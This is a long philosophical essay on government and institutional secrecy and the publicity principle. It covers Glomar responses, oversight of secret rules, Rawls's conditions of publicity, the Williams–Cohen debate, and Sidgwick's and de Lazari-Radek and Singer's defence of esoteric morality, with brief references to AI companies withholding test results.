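The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists can pass the publicity test if the test is applied to the rule that permits the refusal. If officials may legitimately withhold a document, and admitting that it exists would defeat the purpose of withholding it, they may withhold the admission too. A government can announce that rule without defeating it, as long as people can debate the legitimate grounds and someone checks how officials use them. Agencies sometimes cite a public rule. A court order in *Pickering v. CIA* (2026) quotes a letter in which the CIA would not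 confirm or deny having records of a classified link with a lawyer's client. The agency cited a numbered section of a published executive order, so the lawyer could at least look up the rule.

This is the limit of second-order publicity. The rule is public, and everything beneath it is secret, including whether there is anything to hide. If an agency would not confirm or deny that it had a *policy* on unmasking, even the rule would no longer be public. The judges in the 2025 case did not have to decide whether an agency could do that, because, according to Notice & Comment, they read the request as covering records about the named members and not general policy documents.

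A case about the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi shows how much a Glomar reply can conceal. The plaintiffs wanted records showing whether four American intelligence agencies had known beforehand of a threat to his life. According to Justia's summary of *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021), the agencies would not confirm or deny having such records, and an appeals court upheld their refusal. The agencies may well have had sources to protect, but the same reply would also protect an official who knew of the threat and did nothing, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is protecting a source or such an official.

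### A rule that covers anything

A public rule gives no protection if it permits officials to hide whatever they like. The rule "We may keep secret whatever national security requires" is public and open to debate, but it prohibits almost no secrets. An AI company's rule of withholding "anything unsafe to share" would have the same flaw.

Mokrosinska's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes how this happened with British Cabinet minutes. The government refused to release minutes of discussions about military action in Iraq, using a legal power to block disclosure in "exceptional circumstances". The Attorney General argued that ministers must be able to challenge one another in private, above all on the most sensitive subjects. The Information Commissioner pointed out that, by this reasoning, the most significant minutes, which people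 had most reason to ask about, would always count as exceptional.

A stricter threshold may not hold either. If the rule permits secrecy only when a threat passes a certain level of severity, officials can argue for lowering that level when an unforeseen threat arises, and they can make the same argument about the next one. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet, whom Mokrosinska cites, similarly argues that if we list every emergency that would justify suspending the law, a government can claim that an unlisted crisis justifies suspending the list.

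Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot give a state the authority to break its ordinary principles in secret. At most, people may later find that they have no reason to regret what officials did. The philosopher David Owen calls this "vindication" to distinguish it from a justification that officials could have given beforehand. Mokrosinska's conclusion seems right about secrets that fall outside every published rule, but it should not count against the police raid, because the warrant rule justified the raid beforehand on grounds that anyone could have read.

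One way to tell a real rule from an empty one is to check whether there is something officials would like to hide but are not allowed to. The warrant rule passes this test, because the police would sometimes want to conceal a raid on the wrong house. The American order on classification also passes on paper, since it forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

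Officials can also make a good rule ineffective by interpreting it in secret. Pozen recounts that after the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration privately decided that the president could order electronic surveillance of Americans in violation of the statute governing it. Anyone could read the statute, but until the press revealed the surveillance, readers were misled about what the government was doing. In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) finds secret rules, directives or legal interpretations behind surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings. To make a rule public, officials therefore also have to publish how they interpret it. Congress took a step in this direction in 2008 by requiring the attorney general to give four of its committees the surveillance court's significant interpretations of the statute, though the public was still entitled only to statistics.

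### Knowing whether officials followed the rule

Even if a rule is narrow and everyone knows how officials interpret it, citizens who cannot see the secrets cannot tell whether officials follow it. Pitseys leaves open whether anyone can judge the reasons for hiding something without seeing it, but often they cannot. For example, a reviewer has to know who an informant is and whom she informed on to judge whether naming her would endanger her.

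When the public cannot see an act, someone else has to check it. Stirnimann, in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, asks for at least "another pair of eyes" with no affiliation to the authority that is hiding the information. Pozen argues that the variety of people who know a secret can matter more than their number. If Justice Department lawyers learned of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader, they would probably object, because their main job is to enforce the law. Congress is also useful, because its rival parties have an incentive to expose each other. The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that overseers who work in secret solve the problem, because the public cannot see what they do either. Eventual disclosure helps because it lets people judge the overseers as well as the officials.

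Judges can be a serious check only if they may look at the evidence. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the CIA's Glomar reply in *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency*, the ACLU of DC pointed to a disagreement among American courts in its 2024 Supreme Court petition. One federal appeals court lets a judge reviewing a Glomar reply weigh any relevant evidence that the records exist, while the other approach counts only the agency's own official acknowledgements. The first approach is better for publicity, because under the second an agency controls both the secret and the only evidence that can be used against it. But the agencies are right that an official admission can harm relations with another country even when the story has already been widely reported.

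### Secrets nobody suspects

Almost every check described so far depends on somebody knowing enough to ask. Such checks work only for shallow secrets, which people know or suspect exist, and not for deep ones. A freedom-of-information request has to describe the records, and a lawsuit needs a complaint. Pozen warns that such tools may even lead officials to keep deeper secrets to escape them.

The argument from consent also fails. People can sensibly agree not to know an informant's name, but Pozen doubts that they can rationally agree to activities they will know nothing about, and compares this to voting to give up the vote. Officials also cannot rely on their belief that the public would accept the activities, because testing that belief would require telling more people, which would make the secret less deep.

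The standard argument that officials speak more frankly in private also gives little support to deep secrecy. The public knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases behind closed doors, and this doesn't seem to make the justices less frank. To speak frankly, officials need to keep what they say secret, but they rarely need to hide that they met. Deep secrecy does prevent objections, but the person keeping the secret usually benefits most from that.

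Some deep secrets are harmless. Pozen mentions the surprise birthday party, where the guest suspects nothing and would prefer it that way. The guest also finds out within hours and can then complain to the host. A hidden government programme, by contrast, may last for years, and if it is exposed, it may be because a frustrated insider could find no other way to object. Pozen suggests this is why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's surveillance.

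Knowing that a secret exists, however, is not enough. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that shallow secrets can conceal illegal conduct too. Under Stalin, as Pozen notes, everybody in the Soviet Union knew that certain acts could land them in a labour camp, although no official list existed. This knowledge could be used to frighten people but not to hold anyone to account, because nobody could safely debate a rule that the government did not acknowledge.

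Officials will sometimes believe they cannot tell any outsider that a policy exists. Pozen finds such secrecy less objectionable when officials have clear authority to act, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, and would cause severe harm by disclosing the policy. They should also admit what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. These are reasons to be lenient about a rare exception, but a rule that routinely relied on them would not constrain officials.

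For ordinary use, a secrecy rule should meet six conditions:

- People could read the rule before anyone relied on it, along with any official interpretation that changes what it permits.
- They can tell from it what kinds of activity may be going on in secret. The details still missing would help someone obstruct the activity but would give the people affected no new reason to object.
- The grounds for secrecy are specific enough that an outsider can name something officials would like to hide and may not.
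- It is clear who decides, and that person's authority over the activity comes from somewhere other than the secrecy rule.
- The secrecy ends at a known date or event, while people can still hold someone responsible. If a detail such as an informant's name must stay secret for good, the rule makes that exception openly.
- Someone independent of the secret-keepers can see the hidden material, can order its release, and regularly publishes how often officials have used the rule and how often they have broken it.

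## Rawls on why people must be able to know the principles they live under

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens of a just society should be able to know the principles behind their basic institutions, the beliefs that support those principles, and the whole case for them. A society would fall short of this standard if its citizens could read a rule about secrecy but not know what officials believed when they adopted it.

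Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing who they will be in it. He calls this choice the original position. The people choosing, whom he calls the parties, don't know their class, talents, values or generation. They know the general facts about human society, including economics and psychology. They choose from a short list of traditional theories, including utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce as much happiness as possible.

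### Publicity as a condition on principles

Rawls sets five conditions for a theory to get onto the list. Its principles must be general, so that they name no particular person, and they must apply to everyone. They must also be public, rank conflicting claims, and be final, with no higher standard to appeal to. Rawls thinks these conditions are reasonable because the principles have to settle the claims people make on their institutions and on one another. He doesn't derive them from the meaning of "right" or "moral". Publicity matters because it would be hard to settle a dispute using a principle that one side didn't know about.

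Under the publicity condition, the parties assume not only that everyone will follow the principles, but also that everyone will know as much about them as if they had all agreed to them. Suppose every doctor in a country quietly gives scarce hospital beds to the patients with the most years left to live. The rule may look good if we only imagine everyone following it, because it saves more years of life. But if everyone also knows about it, we have to count the seventy-year-olds who stop going to hospital and the families who lie about their parents' ages.

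Rawls credits Kant with the idea, though the only explicit discussion he knew of in Kant's work was in the appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*. A maxim either passes or fails Kant's test, but Rawls's parties compare whole theories by how well each would work if everyone knew that society was following it.

The publicity condition rules out few options, since Rawls says that the five conditions together exclude only various kinds of egoism. Utilitarianism therefore stays on the parties' list, but they must judge it as a public doctrine. A utilitarian cannot win them over by adding that it works best when few people know about it.

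In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls applies the five conditions to all ethical principles. He later required publicity only of principles for political institutions, and left open whether moral theories in general must be public.

### Principles, beliefs and the full justification

In lectures he gave in 1980, Rawls divided publicity into three levels, and he kept the division in *Political Liberalism* (2005):

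- Citizens accept the principles of justice, know that other citizens accept them too, and know or reasonably believe that their main institutions satisfy them.
- Citizens know the general beliefs that support the principles. These come from common sense and settled science, and concern such things as human psychology and how institutions work.
- Citizens know the complete justification of the principles, or can at least look it up.

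A society that meets all three has what Rawls calls full publicity. Take a society that allows higher pay only where it improves the position of the worst-off, which is roughly Rawls's "difference principle". Its citizens should know this principle and be able to tell that wages and taxes broadly follow it. They should also know that unequal pay is justified by the belief that some people will train for years as surgeons or engineers only if they earn more afterwards. A citizen who wonders why the worst-off come first should be able to find the whole argument, including the original position.

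Under full publicity, the citizens of the imagined society can know everything that the philosopher who imagined them knows. The title of Brian Kogelmann's chapter on the subject, *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021), describes this idea well. Rawls didn't expect many citizens to study the theory that closely, and he admitted that it was a fantasy to suppose that books like his would be part of the public culture.

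*Rawls on Freedom and Equality* (2013) explains that Rawls wanted full publicity because basic institutions can shape people's characters and aims, and free and equal people should be in a position to know about that influence and accept it. Rawls also hoped that a society with full publicity would not need ideology in Marx's sense, meaning false beliefs that people must hold for their institutions to keep working. He recognised that publicity could not guarantee this, since everyone may share the same mistake, but he thought free inquiry tends to expose such mistakes over time.

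The complete justification came to include less as Rawls's views changed. In *A Theory of Justice*, everyone in the ideal society holds the same broad moral philosophy. Rawls later decided this was impossible, because free people will always disagree about religion and philosophy. The public case for the principles therefore had to use only political values, such as equal liberty, though a Catholic and an atheist could each add reasons of their own. *Taking reasonable pluralism seriously* (Freyenhagen, 2011) describes two further steps. Each citizen checks whether their own worldview lets them support the principles, and then looks for assurance that enough other citizens can do the same.

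### Legitimacy and public reason

Under Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is rightful only when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to accept. This means nobody may force you to obey on fundamental matters for reasons you could not reasonably be expected to accept.

Rawls bases the principle on two facts about democratic government. The state can use force to make people obey, and in a democracy that force belongs to all citizens together, each with an equal share. A group that uses this force on fundamental matters for reasons only its own members could accept is treating a common power as its private property.

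The principle allows for some people to be outvoted. Rawls says that people can rarely expect unanimity, so a reasonable constitution lets majorities decide. He also says that legitimacy applies to the general structure of political authority.

Rawls calls the reasons that meet this standard public reason. His essay *Public Reason Revisited* presents it as an account of how a constitutional government should relate to its citizens and how citizens should relate to one another. Suppose a minister wants to close shops on Sundays because God commands a day of rest. Citizens of other faiths can't be expected to accept that, so the minister needs another argument, perhaps that shop workers should have a day off when their children are home.

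But the minister may not believe the argument about shop workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the insincerity objection. People whose real reasons are unwelcome may offer others they don't find persuasive. A rule about which reasons to offer therefore doesn't ensure that anyone learns the real reasons for a decision.

The principle of legitimacy also leaves a gap, because "can reasonably be expected to accept" sounds hypothetical. Perhaps a government could satisfy it with an excellent justification that it keeps secret. Besch, in *Public justification in political liberalism*, describes a dispute about whom Rawls owes a justification. Jonathan Quong thinks Rawls owes it to the imaginary citizens of an ideal society. Besch thinks those owed it include real people who are reasonable in Rawls's sense, and points out that Rawls tests a theory of justice by whether "you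 and me" can endorse it after reflection. Besch's reading seems better suited to a principle about force, since governments use force on real people.

### Why real people should be able to know

Even if legitimacy requires a justification that real people could accept, it doesn't follow that they must be able to learn what that justification is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three arguments for this further requirement in the Rawlsian literature.

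One argument, from political autonomy, rests mainly on the premise that every citizen has a weighty interest in freely identifying with the constraints they live under, which means understanding and endorsing the reasons for them. Its other premise is that people can't do this when the reasons are hidden. Suppose the police impose a curfew because they expect a riot, but tell residents there is a gas leak. A woman who stays indoors because of the supposed leak has obeyed the curfew, but she has had no chance to endorse the real reason for it, even if that reason is a good one.

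Critics including Joseph Raz and Steven Wall doubt that this interest is important enough to justify public reason. Public reason prevents people from relying on some sound reasons because others may reject them, and only a very important interest could justify that. The objection is weaker against publicity, because officials who have to publish their reasons don't have to give any of them up, although publishing can be dangerous or have other drawbacks.

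In the argument from civic friendship, Rawls compares citizens to the players in an orchestra, who take pride in a performance that none of them could give alone. The argument assumes that maintaining just institutions together is a good of this kind. It also assumes that citizens can enjoy this good only if they can see one another doing their part under shared principles, just as a violinist in a soundproof booth could play every note correctly and still not share in the performance. Finally, it assumes that this good is valuable enough to justify the drawbacks of publicity.

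The most doubtful premise is that citizens must share principles. Kogelmann, Simon Caney and Paul Billingham, among others, argue that democracies can achieve civic friendship just as well without public reason. People who disagree about justice still fill sandbags together during a flood, though they need to know about the flood to do so.

The argument from stability is purely practical. Its premise is that people are more likely to support institutions they see as just. If so, publicity helps just institutions last by letting people see that they are just. The argument doesn't apply to unjust institutions, but there is no reason to want those to last.

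But ignorance can be stabilising too. A government that hides the weakness of its banks may keep everyone calm for years. Rawls can reply that he wanted stability "for the right reasons", which, as Freyenhagen explains, means that people support their institutions on moral grounds and not because of a balance of power. A consensus that came from brainwashing would not count. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument less practical than it first appeared, since it now depends on the premise that people's support should rest on reasons they understand. That premise is very close to the argument from autonomy, so the case for publicity depends mainly on that argument.

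Freyenhagen also doubts that Rawls gives good grounds to hope for this kind of stability. Rawls does not show that citizens will put political values, however important, ahead of, say, religious ones when the two conflict. Freyenhagen thinks a more modest agreement, on avoiding great evils, could secure much the same benefits.

### Beliefs that citizens are not allowed to share

Suppose a government announces that it will spend its flood budget where it will save the most lives, and everyone accepts the principle. Its engineers then conclude, in secret, that an old dam above one town could fail within ten years. The government moves half the budget to that town without explaining why. People elsewhere know the principle, but they can't tell whether the decision follows from it or is a favour to a town that might swing the next election. The people below the dam can't argue that they would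 prefer to move, because they don't know about the danger.

The government has justified its principle to these citizens but not its decision, because the decision also depends on a belief about the dam and the citizens have only the principle. When decision-makers act on beliefs about the world that citizens may not share, they fail to justify their decisions to those citizens, even though the citizens know the principles.

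Rawls never discussed this question, so this conclusion extends his view, and by more than it may seem. He wanted general beliefs to be public, such as beliefs about how people respond to incentives, and the parties use these to choose principles. The condition of one dam is a particular fact, which matters only when someone applies a principle.

Still, two parts of his theory support the extension. Rawls thought citizens must agree on rules of evidence as well as principles, so that they can judge for themselves whether institutions satisfy the principles and which policies would do so best. Those rules are not much use to people who are not allowed to see the evidence. He also wanted citizens to know, or reasonably believe, that their institutions are just, and they can hardly know this if the facts that would settle it are secret.

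Both kinds of belief about AI can be hidden. If an unpublished test shows that a model can break into hospital networks, that is a particular fact, and hiding it prevents people from judging whether officials are protecting them fairly. If a government privately concludes that machines will soon do most paid work, that is a general belief, and hiding it may be more serious. The usual case for unequal pay is that society needs people to train and work hard. If officials stopped believing that, citizens would be defending their economic system with an argument their government no longer accepted.

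Some facts can stay secret, such as the code that opens the dam's gates or the date of a police raid. If an independent panel confirms under a public rule that the engineers' report supports the spending, citizens have a good reason to trust the decision, though they can't point out anything the panel missed.

### Williams and Cohen on checking other people's compliance

Rawls thought people should also be able to see whether others are following the principles. In *Seeing Justice Done* (2021), Kogelmann compares this with the legal maxim that justice must be seen to be done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the idea into three requirements: principles of justice must not depend on anyone's ignorance, they must give clear instructions that people can follow with information they can get, and others must be able to verify compliance. Rawls therefore preferred to measure people's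 shares by things like income and rights instead of welfare, which nobody can measure accurately.

In 1998 the philosopher Andrew Williams used these requirements against the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen thought that Rawls demanded too little of talented people. He argued that if surgeons really believe the worst-off should come first, they should not need extra pay to do the work that helps the worst-off most. He concluded that a just society needs an egalitarian ethos as well as fair laws, so that people consider the worst-off when they choose their jobs. Cohen allowed for unusually burdensome work and a reasonable amount of self-interest.

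A doctor can run a clinic in a poor district for £70,000 a year or do cosmetic surgery for £200,000. Under a flat tax of 40%, the surgeon owes £80,000, and the tax office can easily check whether it has been paid. It is much harder to check whether the doctor is following Cohen's ethos. We would have to know which job does more for the worst-off, when the surgeon's tax might pay for two nurses at the clinic. We would also have to know whether the clinic would make this doctor unusually miserable, and how much self-interest is reasonable. The neighbours can't work this out, and the doctor may not be able to either. Williams concludes that such an ethos can't provide a public standard, and that this is a reason not to treat it as a requirement of justice.

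Cohen replies that we accept plenty of requirements that nobody can check. Suppose a husband says he can't do the washing-up because his back hurts. To know whether he is being fair to his wife, we would have to know how bad his back is and compare everything else the two of them do. But it would be absurd to conclude that justice doesn't apply to housework. In the Second World War, people in Britain felt that everyone should "do his bit", though no one could have stated exactly how much that was. Cohen thinks a sincere and reasonably effective effort is enough.

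Defenders of public rules can concede these cases and still argue that such rules are needed where the sacrifice is large compared with the good it does. Doing the washing-up is a small sacrifice, and winning the war was worth a large one. But without a clear standard for choosing a career, a conscientious doctor may spend thirty years in a job they hate when justice never required it. People who make large sacrifices also have a reasonable interest in knowing that others aren't taking advantage of them. This reply is plausible, although it leaves open what to do when the sacrifice and the good it does are about equal.

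Cohen's examples give little support to secrecy, because nobody in them is hiding anything. The husband who makes an honest guess about his back is acting in good faith, but he wouldn't be if he hid a letter from his doctor saying he had recovered. So even if Cohen is right that justice doesn't require checking, people can still complain about someone who deliberately makes checking impossible.

### How far Rawls's argument reaches

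Rawls was writing about the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, social and economic institutions and how they fit together. His 1985 article *Justice As Fairness* treats any extension beyond the basic structure as a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* quotes his remark that the correct principle for anything "depends on the nature of that thing". He also thought that most legislation, including laws on pollution, need not meet the strict standards he set for constitutional questions. A decision about one dam or one AI model seems closer to a pollution law than to a constitutional question.

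This objection defeats any claim that Rawls himself condemned secret decisions of this kind. It has less force against the extension, because we can ask why he singled out basic institutions. He did so partly because they deeply affect people's lives and partly because people can't easily leave them. Rawls allowed churches, universities and firms to reason in their own non-public ways, and his examples even include a scientific association assessing the harm from a nuclear accident. He thought people accept a church's authority freely because they can quit, but can escape the state's power only by leaving its territory.

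The people below the dam did not join an association they could leave, and neither did people exposed to a dangerous AI system, whether or not the company that built it counts as a basic institution. Rawls's reasons therefore seem to apply to single decisions whose effects are as deep and as hard to escape as those of a constitution, though they don't apply to routine decisions such as when to repair potholes.

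Another difficulty is that the only beliefs Rawls admitted into public reason were common sense and the uncontroversial methods and conclusions of science. He excluded elaborate economic theories that are disputed. Predictions about advanced AI are at least as disputed, so perhaps they fall outside public reason and citizens have no claim to hear them.

If a belief is too controversial for officials to use openly to justify a fundamental decision, acting on it in secret does not make it more suitable. Scientists settle questions by checking one another's work, so a belief that only insiders may examine can hardly count as settled.

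Rawls's limit causes trouble in an emergency. If three of ten engineers expect the dam to collapse this winter, the government can't wait for the other seven to agree. It can, however, publish the disagreement along with its decision, because it is not controversial that three of the engineers expect a collapse.

Rawls requires that citizens know their fellow citizens accept the same principles. In *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021), Kogelmann argues that a diverse society needs this knowledge for social unity, but that producing it is "riddled with difficulties", and he considers his own proposals for doing so deeply imperfect. He is also wary of publicity in other settings, and argues in *Democracy Thrives in Darkness* (2021) that legislators should vote by secret ballot.

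It would be difficult to know what other people believe about justice. People who reject equal rights may have good reasons to keep quiet about it, and two people can vote for the same party because of opposite beliefs about justice. If Kogelmann is right, no real society will fully meet Rawls's standard.

However, the difficulty is finding out what millions of people sincerely believe, and a government doesn't need to know that to publish an engineers' report. Anyone could then read the report and see that everyone else could too, which is close enough to common knowledge for the people below the dam to start organising.

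## The case for secret morality, from Sidgwick to Singer

Kant and Rawls both object to policies or principles that work only while people don't know about them. But the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that some acts are right only if they stay secret, and that this doctrine should stay secret too.

Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he judged acts by how much happiness they produce. He called his conclusion paradoxical and admitted that most people think secrecy can't make a bad act good. He accepted the conclusion anyway because he thought it followed from utilitarianism.

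### Sidgwick's argument, step by step

Sidgwick starts with an exception to the rule against lying that needs no secrecy. A utilitarian may approve of lying to someone who asks how you voted in a secret ballot, because it is better if the questioner doesn't find out. The lie may make people distrust what anyone says about their vote, but that distrust helps keep the ballot secret. If these reasons are good, they are good for every voter, so the exception can be made part of the rule and everyone can know about it.

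In the harder cases, a person thinks an act is right but would not want everyone to follow the same rule. Sidgwick's argument about these cases runs roughly as follows:

1. An act is right if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain than anything else the person could do.
2. An act can meet this standard even if it would be disastrous for everyone to do the same. An army may break a bridge that a single traveller crosses safely.
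3. Kant's demand that we act only on rules we could will for everyone doesn't rule out such an act. Sidgwick accepts only that what is right for one person is right for everyone in the same position, and the position may include believing that few others will do the same.
4. Whether others do the same can depend on whether they hear about the act and conclude that it is allowed.
5. The same act can therefore be right in secret and wrong in the open. It may also be right to recommend something privately but not publicly, or to teach it to one group but not another. If secrecy is perfect, an act may be right even though it would be wrong to recommend it to a single friend.
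6. Still, it is useful for people to believe that secrecy can't make a wrong act right. People already want to hide their wrongdoing, and disapproval can restrain them only if others find out.
7. A utilitarian should avoid weakening that useful belief. The doctrine that secrecy can make an act right should therefore stay comparatively secret. If that proves difficult, it may be best for most people to reject the doctrine.

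Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the result "conspiratorial utilitarianism" because the enlightened few hide even the fact that they are hiding something. It fails second-order publicity because the rule that permits the secrecy is also secret.

The Encyclopedia suggests that Sidgwick's doctrine might still pass Kant's publicity test if we describe it broadly enough, for example as the maxim that any means serving the utilitarian ideal are appropriate. A utilitarian could announce that maxim, but it leaves out the deception, which is what would give people a new reason to object.

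### Lying and celibacy

Sidgwick contrasts lying with celibacy to show which exceptions need secrecy. He says that, from a utilitarian point of view, everyone refusing to have children would be the greatest imaginable crime. Yet nobody blames a person who stays single, because plenty of others will have families. We can all openly agree that celibacy is permissible, because people marry from natural inclination and will still want to marry when they know they don't have to.

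It would also be a disaster if everyone lied. But people tell the truth partly because they think lying is wrong. If they came to believe that anyone may lie as long as most others are honest, this moral feeling would fade and honest people would become scarce. So Sidgwick's argument for secrecy applies to rules that people keep because they believe in them.

Sidgwick thought that even here the argument would seldom apply, because a conscientious person could rarely be sure that approving a breach of a useful rule would do no harm. He was also suspicious of professions that relax a moral rule for their own members while everyone else still condemns breaking it. He allowed that this might sometimes be for the best, but thought an enlightened utilitarian would usually try to make the profession obey the ordinary rule, because such exceptions mostly serve the members' convenience.

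### True theories that nobody should believe

Sidgwick's enlightened few keep believing in utilitarianism while other people don't. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a more extreme possibility, a "self-effacing" theory, by whose own standards everyone should believe some other theory. A painter who cares about art for its own sake may bring people more happiness than one who paints in order to make people happy. If most of life is like that, even committed utilitarians ought to forget their utilitarianism.

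Parfit didn't think this would make utilitarianism false. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Ben Eggleston, 2013) quotes Parfit's distinction between the theory we ought morally to try to believe and the theory that is true or best justified. A nervous speaker may perform better if she believes the audience is friendly, but that has no bearing on whether it is friendly.

Bernard Williams, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, tried to turn this into a dilemma. He argued that if utilitarianism is true, it is probably better that people not believe it, and if it is false, this is certainly better. Eggleston replies that Williams uses "better" in two senses. In the first case disbelief is better because it has better results, and in the second because it is correct.

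Parfit's point is sound, but it gives little support to people who keep secrets. If a theory is fully self-effacing, nobody still believes it, so no elite is managing what others believe. His distinction shows that a group may hide a true theory, but not that the group should hide it or that the theory is true.

### De Lazari-Radek and Singer's defence

In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's view on behalf of consequentialists in general. Consequentialists think an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative, whether or not they measure results in happiness.

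The defence has five tenets:

- Some acts are right only if nobody, or almost nobody, learns of them.
- Some people know better than others what is right in certain circumstances, or can learn it better.
- Different kinds of people may need different moral instructions.
- A consequentialist may have to discourage other people from accepting consequentialism.
- Philosophers who support esoteric morality perhaps shouldn't support it openly.

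The idea is older than utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention the "noble lie" in Plato's *Republic*, a myth about people's origins that only the ruling philosophers know to be false. They also cite a Catholic textbook's view that a nurse may tell a worried patient with a fever that his temperature is normal, as long as she silently adds "for someone in your condition".

They give an example for each part of Sidgwick's conclusion, one of which concerns charity. Suppose that people with more than they need ought to give away everything they can spare. If philosophers said so openly, many people might give up on ethics, whereas a public standard of 10% of income might raise far more money. In that case, philosophers should publicly advocate 10%, give more themselves, and tell the truth to the rare friend who could meet the higher standard. Singer had made a similar point in *One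 World* (2002).

In another example, an officer trains a few carefully chosen interrogators to break terrorists psychologically, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. De Lazari-Radek and Singer leave open whether anyone could find people who would use such methods only when justified.

In a third case, a soldier admits to deserting and begs a general for mercy because he has two small children. The penalty is life imprisonment, without exception. Since only one or two trusted people know what he did, the general gives him a post behind the front line, has the records destroyed and orders his officers to forget the matter. The children keep their father, and the rest of the army never learns of the leniency, which might have led other fathers to desert.

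The most shocking example comes from a familiar objection to consequentialism. A surgeon is about to perform a difficult brain operation on a man whose organs could save four other patients. If the man died during surgery, nobody would suspect anything. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing him would be right if it were certain to stay secret and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again in a riskier case. Real surgeons can't be sure of either condition, and patients who feared such killings would avoid hospitals. So they think we should probably teach doctors, even in private, never to consider killing a patient who wants to live.

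These cases differ in how much the secrecy harms the people who don't know the truth. A donor who learns that the true standard was higher than 10% has little to complain about, but the prisoner and the murdered patient have a great deal. Accepting the charity example is therefore not by itself a reason to accept the other two.

### Right acts that people should condemn

Calling an act right is, in a sense, recommending it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore admit that it sounds paradoxical to say the surgeon acts rightly but nobody should recommend what the surgeon did.

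The solution is that recommending is also an act, with its own consequences. Brad Hooker (2010) rejects this position but explains it clearly in *Publicity in Morality*. A thoroughgoing consequentialist judges teaching, blaming, punishing and even feeling guilty by their results. So an act can have the best results, and so can blaming and punishing the person who did it. If the police caught the surgeon, sending the surgeon to prison might be right.

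Sidgwick had already drawn this conclusion, writing that it may be best for A to do something and for B, C and D to blame A for it. His example was rebellion. Most people think that revolts are sometimes necessary, but also that governments should resist them and punish the leaders. Otherwise people would revolt without good cause. Sidgwick thought that governments could punish rebels firmly only if the public condemned them as wrongdoers instead of seeing them as merely unlucky.

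De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the distinction between right acts and praiseworthy ones to defend consequentialism itself. They argue that our horror at the surgeon is valuable because it protects patients in ordinary cases, so it needn't mean that the killing is wrong in this extraordinary one. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects consequentialism because of the horror alone. But we would feel the same horror if the killing *were* wrong, so the explanation removes an objection to consequentialism without giving us a reason to accept it.

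### Three versions of the publicity condition

Eggleston's target is the idea that a moral theory must be fit for people to know and believe. He distinguishes three versions of this condition:

- **The ban on self-effacing theories.** A theory is unacceptable if circumstances may arise in which it requires *everyone* it applies to not to subscribe to it.
- **The ban on esoteric theories.** A theory is unacceptable if circumstances may arise in which it requires *anyone* it applies to not to subscribe to it.
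- **Rawls's condition.** A theory must be one that everyone ought to accept and publicly acknowledge to one another.

Each version is stricter than the one before. Eggleston argues that even the weakest is unreasonable.

Eggleston objects that the publicity condition begs the question against consequentialism. People can't usually choose what to believe, so a theory can require people to disbelieve it only by requiring acts that cause disbelief, such as setting up schools in a certain way. Consequentialists judge those acts, like any others, by their results. Anyone who makes an exception for acts that spread or suppress a moral theory is assuming that consequentialism is wrong. Eggleston allows that critics may assume this, but says they must then defend it as a moral claim and can't present it as a neutral test that any theory has to pass.

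He also argues that nearly every theory fails the condition. Suppose a theory mostly ignores consequences but requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice. Someone might have to choose between an option that leads to a disaster and one that prevents it but somehow causes everyone to stop believing the theory. The theory requires the second option, so it is self-effacing.

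Eggleston thinks Kant's moral theory fails in the same way. A person might have to either tell a forbidden lie or do something that will make all rational beings abandon Kant's theory. If the theory forbids the lie even then, it requires the person to bring about its abandonment. To avoid this result, a theory would absurdly have to rank preserving its own acceptance above every other duty, including the duty not to kill innocent people.

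This argument succeeds against the condition as Eggleston states it, because the words "circumstances may arise" cover any situation we can imagine. He admits that his cases are unlikely to occur and allows that a condition about the actual world might be useful. He quotes the philosopher David Brink, who thinks that having to be hidden in the actual world would make a theory less plausible. So Eggleston shows that publicity can't be an absolute requirement on moral theories, but not that any secret now being kept is justified, and a critic of actual secrecy can accept nearly everything he says.

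### Government House

Williams called Sidgwick's doctrine "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The name suggests officials who teach simple moral rules to the people they govern but break those rules when they think it is for the best. Only the officials understand the real reasons for the rules, while everyone else merely obeys, and the officials never have to justify themselves to the others with reasons they themselves believe.

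De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that it is hard to show paternalism and duplicity are wrong in every case. The general who spares the deserter, for instance, doesn't need to think his soldiers are simple-minded. This is a good answer to the claim that all esoteric morality is colonial in spirit. It is less convincing about the tenets that some people know better and that different people need different instructions, because in politics the people who can act on those tenets usually already hold power.

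Hooker's alternative is rule-consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. He adds that the rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use when justifying themselves to others. A publicly known rule that let surgeons kill patients for their organs would keep sick people away from hospitals, so on Hooker's view the killing is wrong even if nobody finds out. In an earlier book, Hooker condemned the paternalistic duplicity in Sidgwick's proposal as wrong even if it produced the most good.

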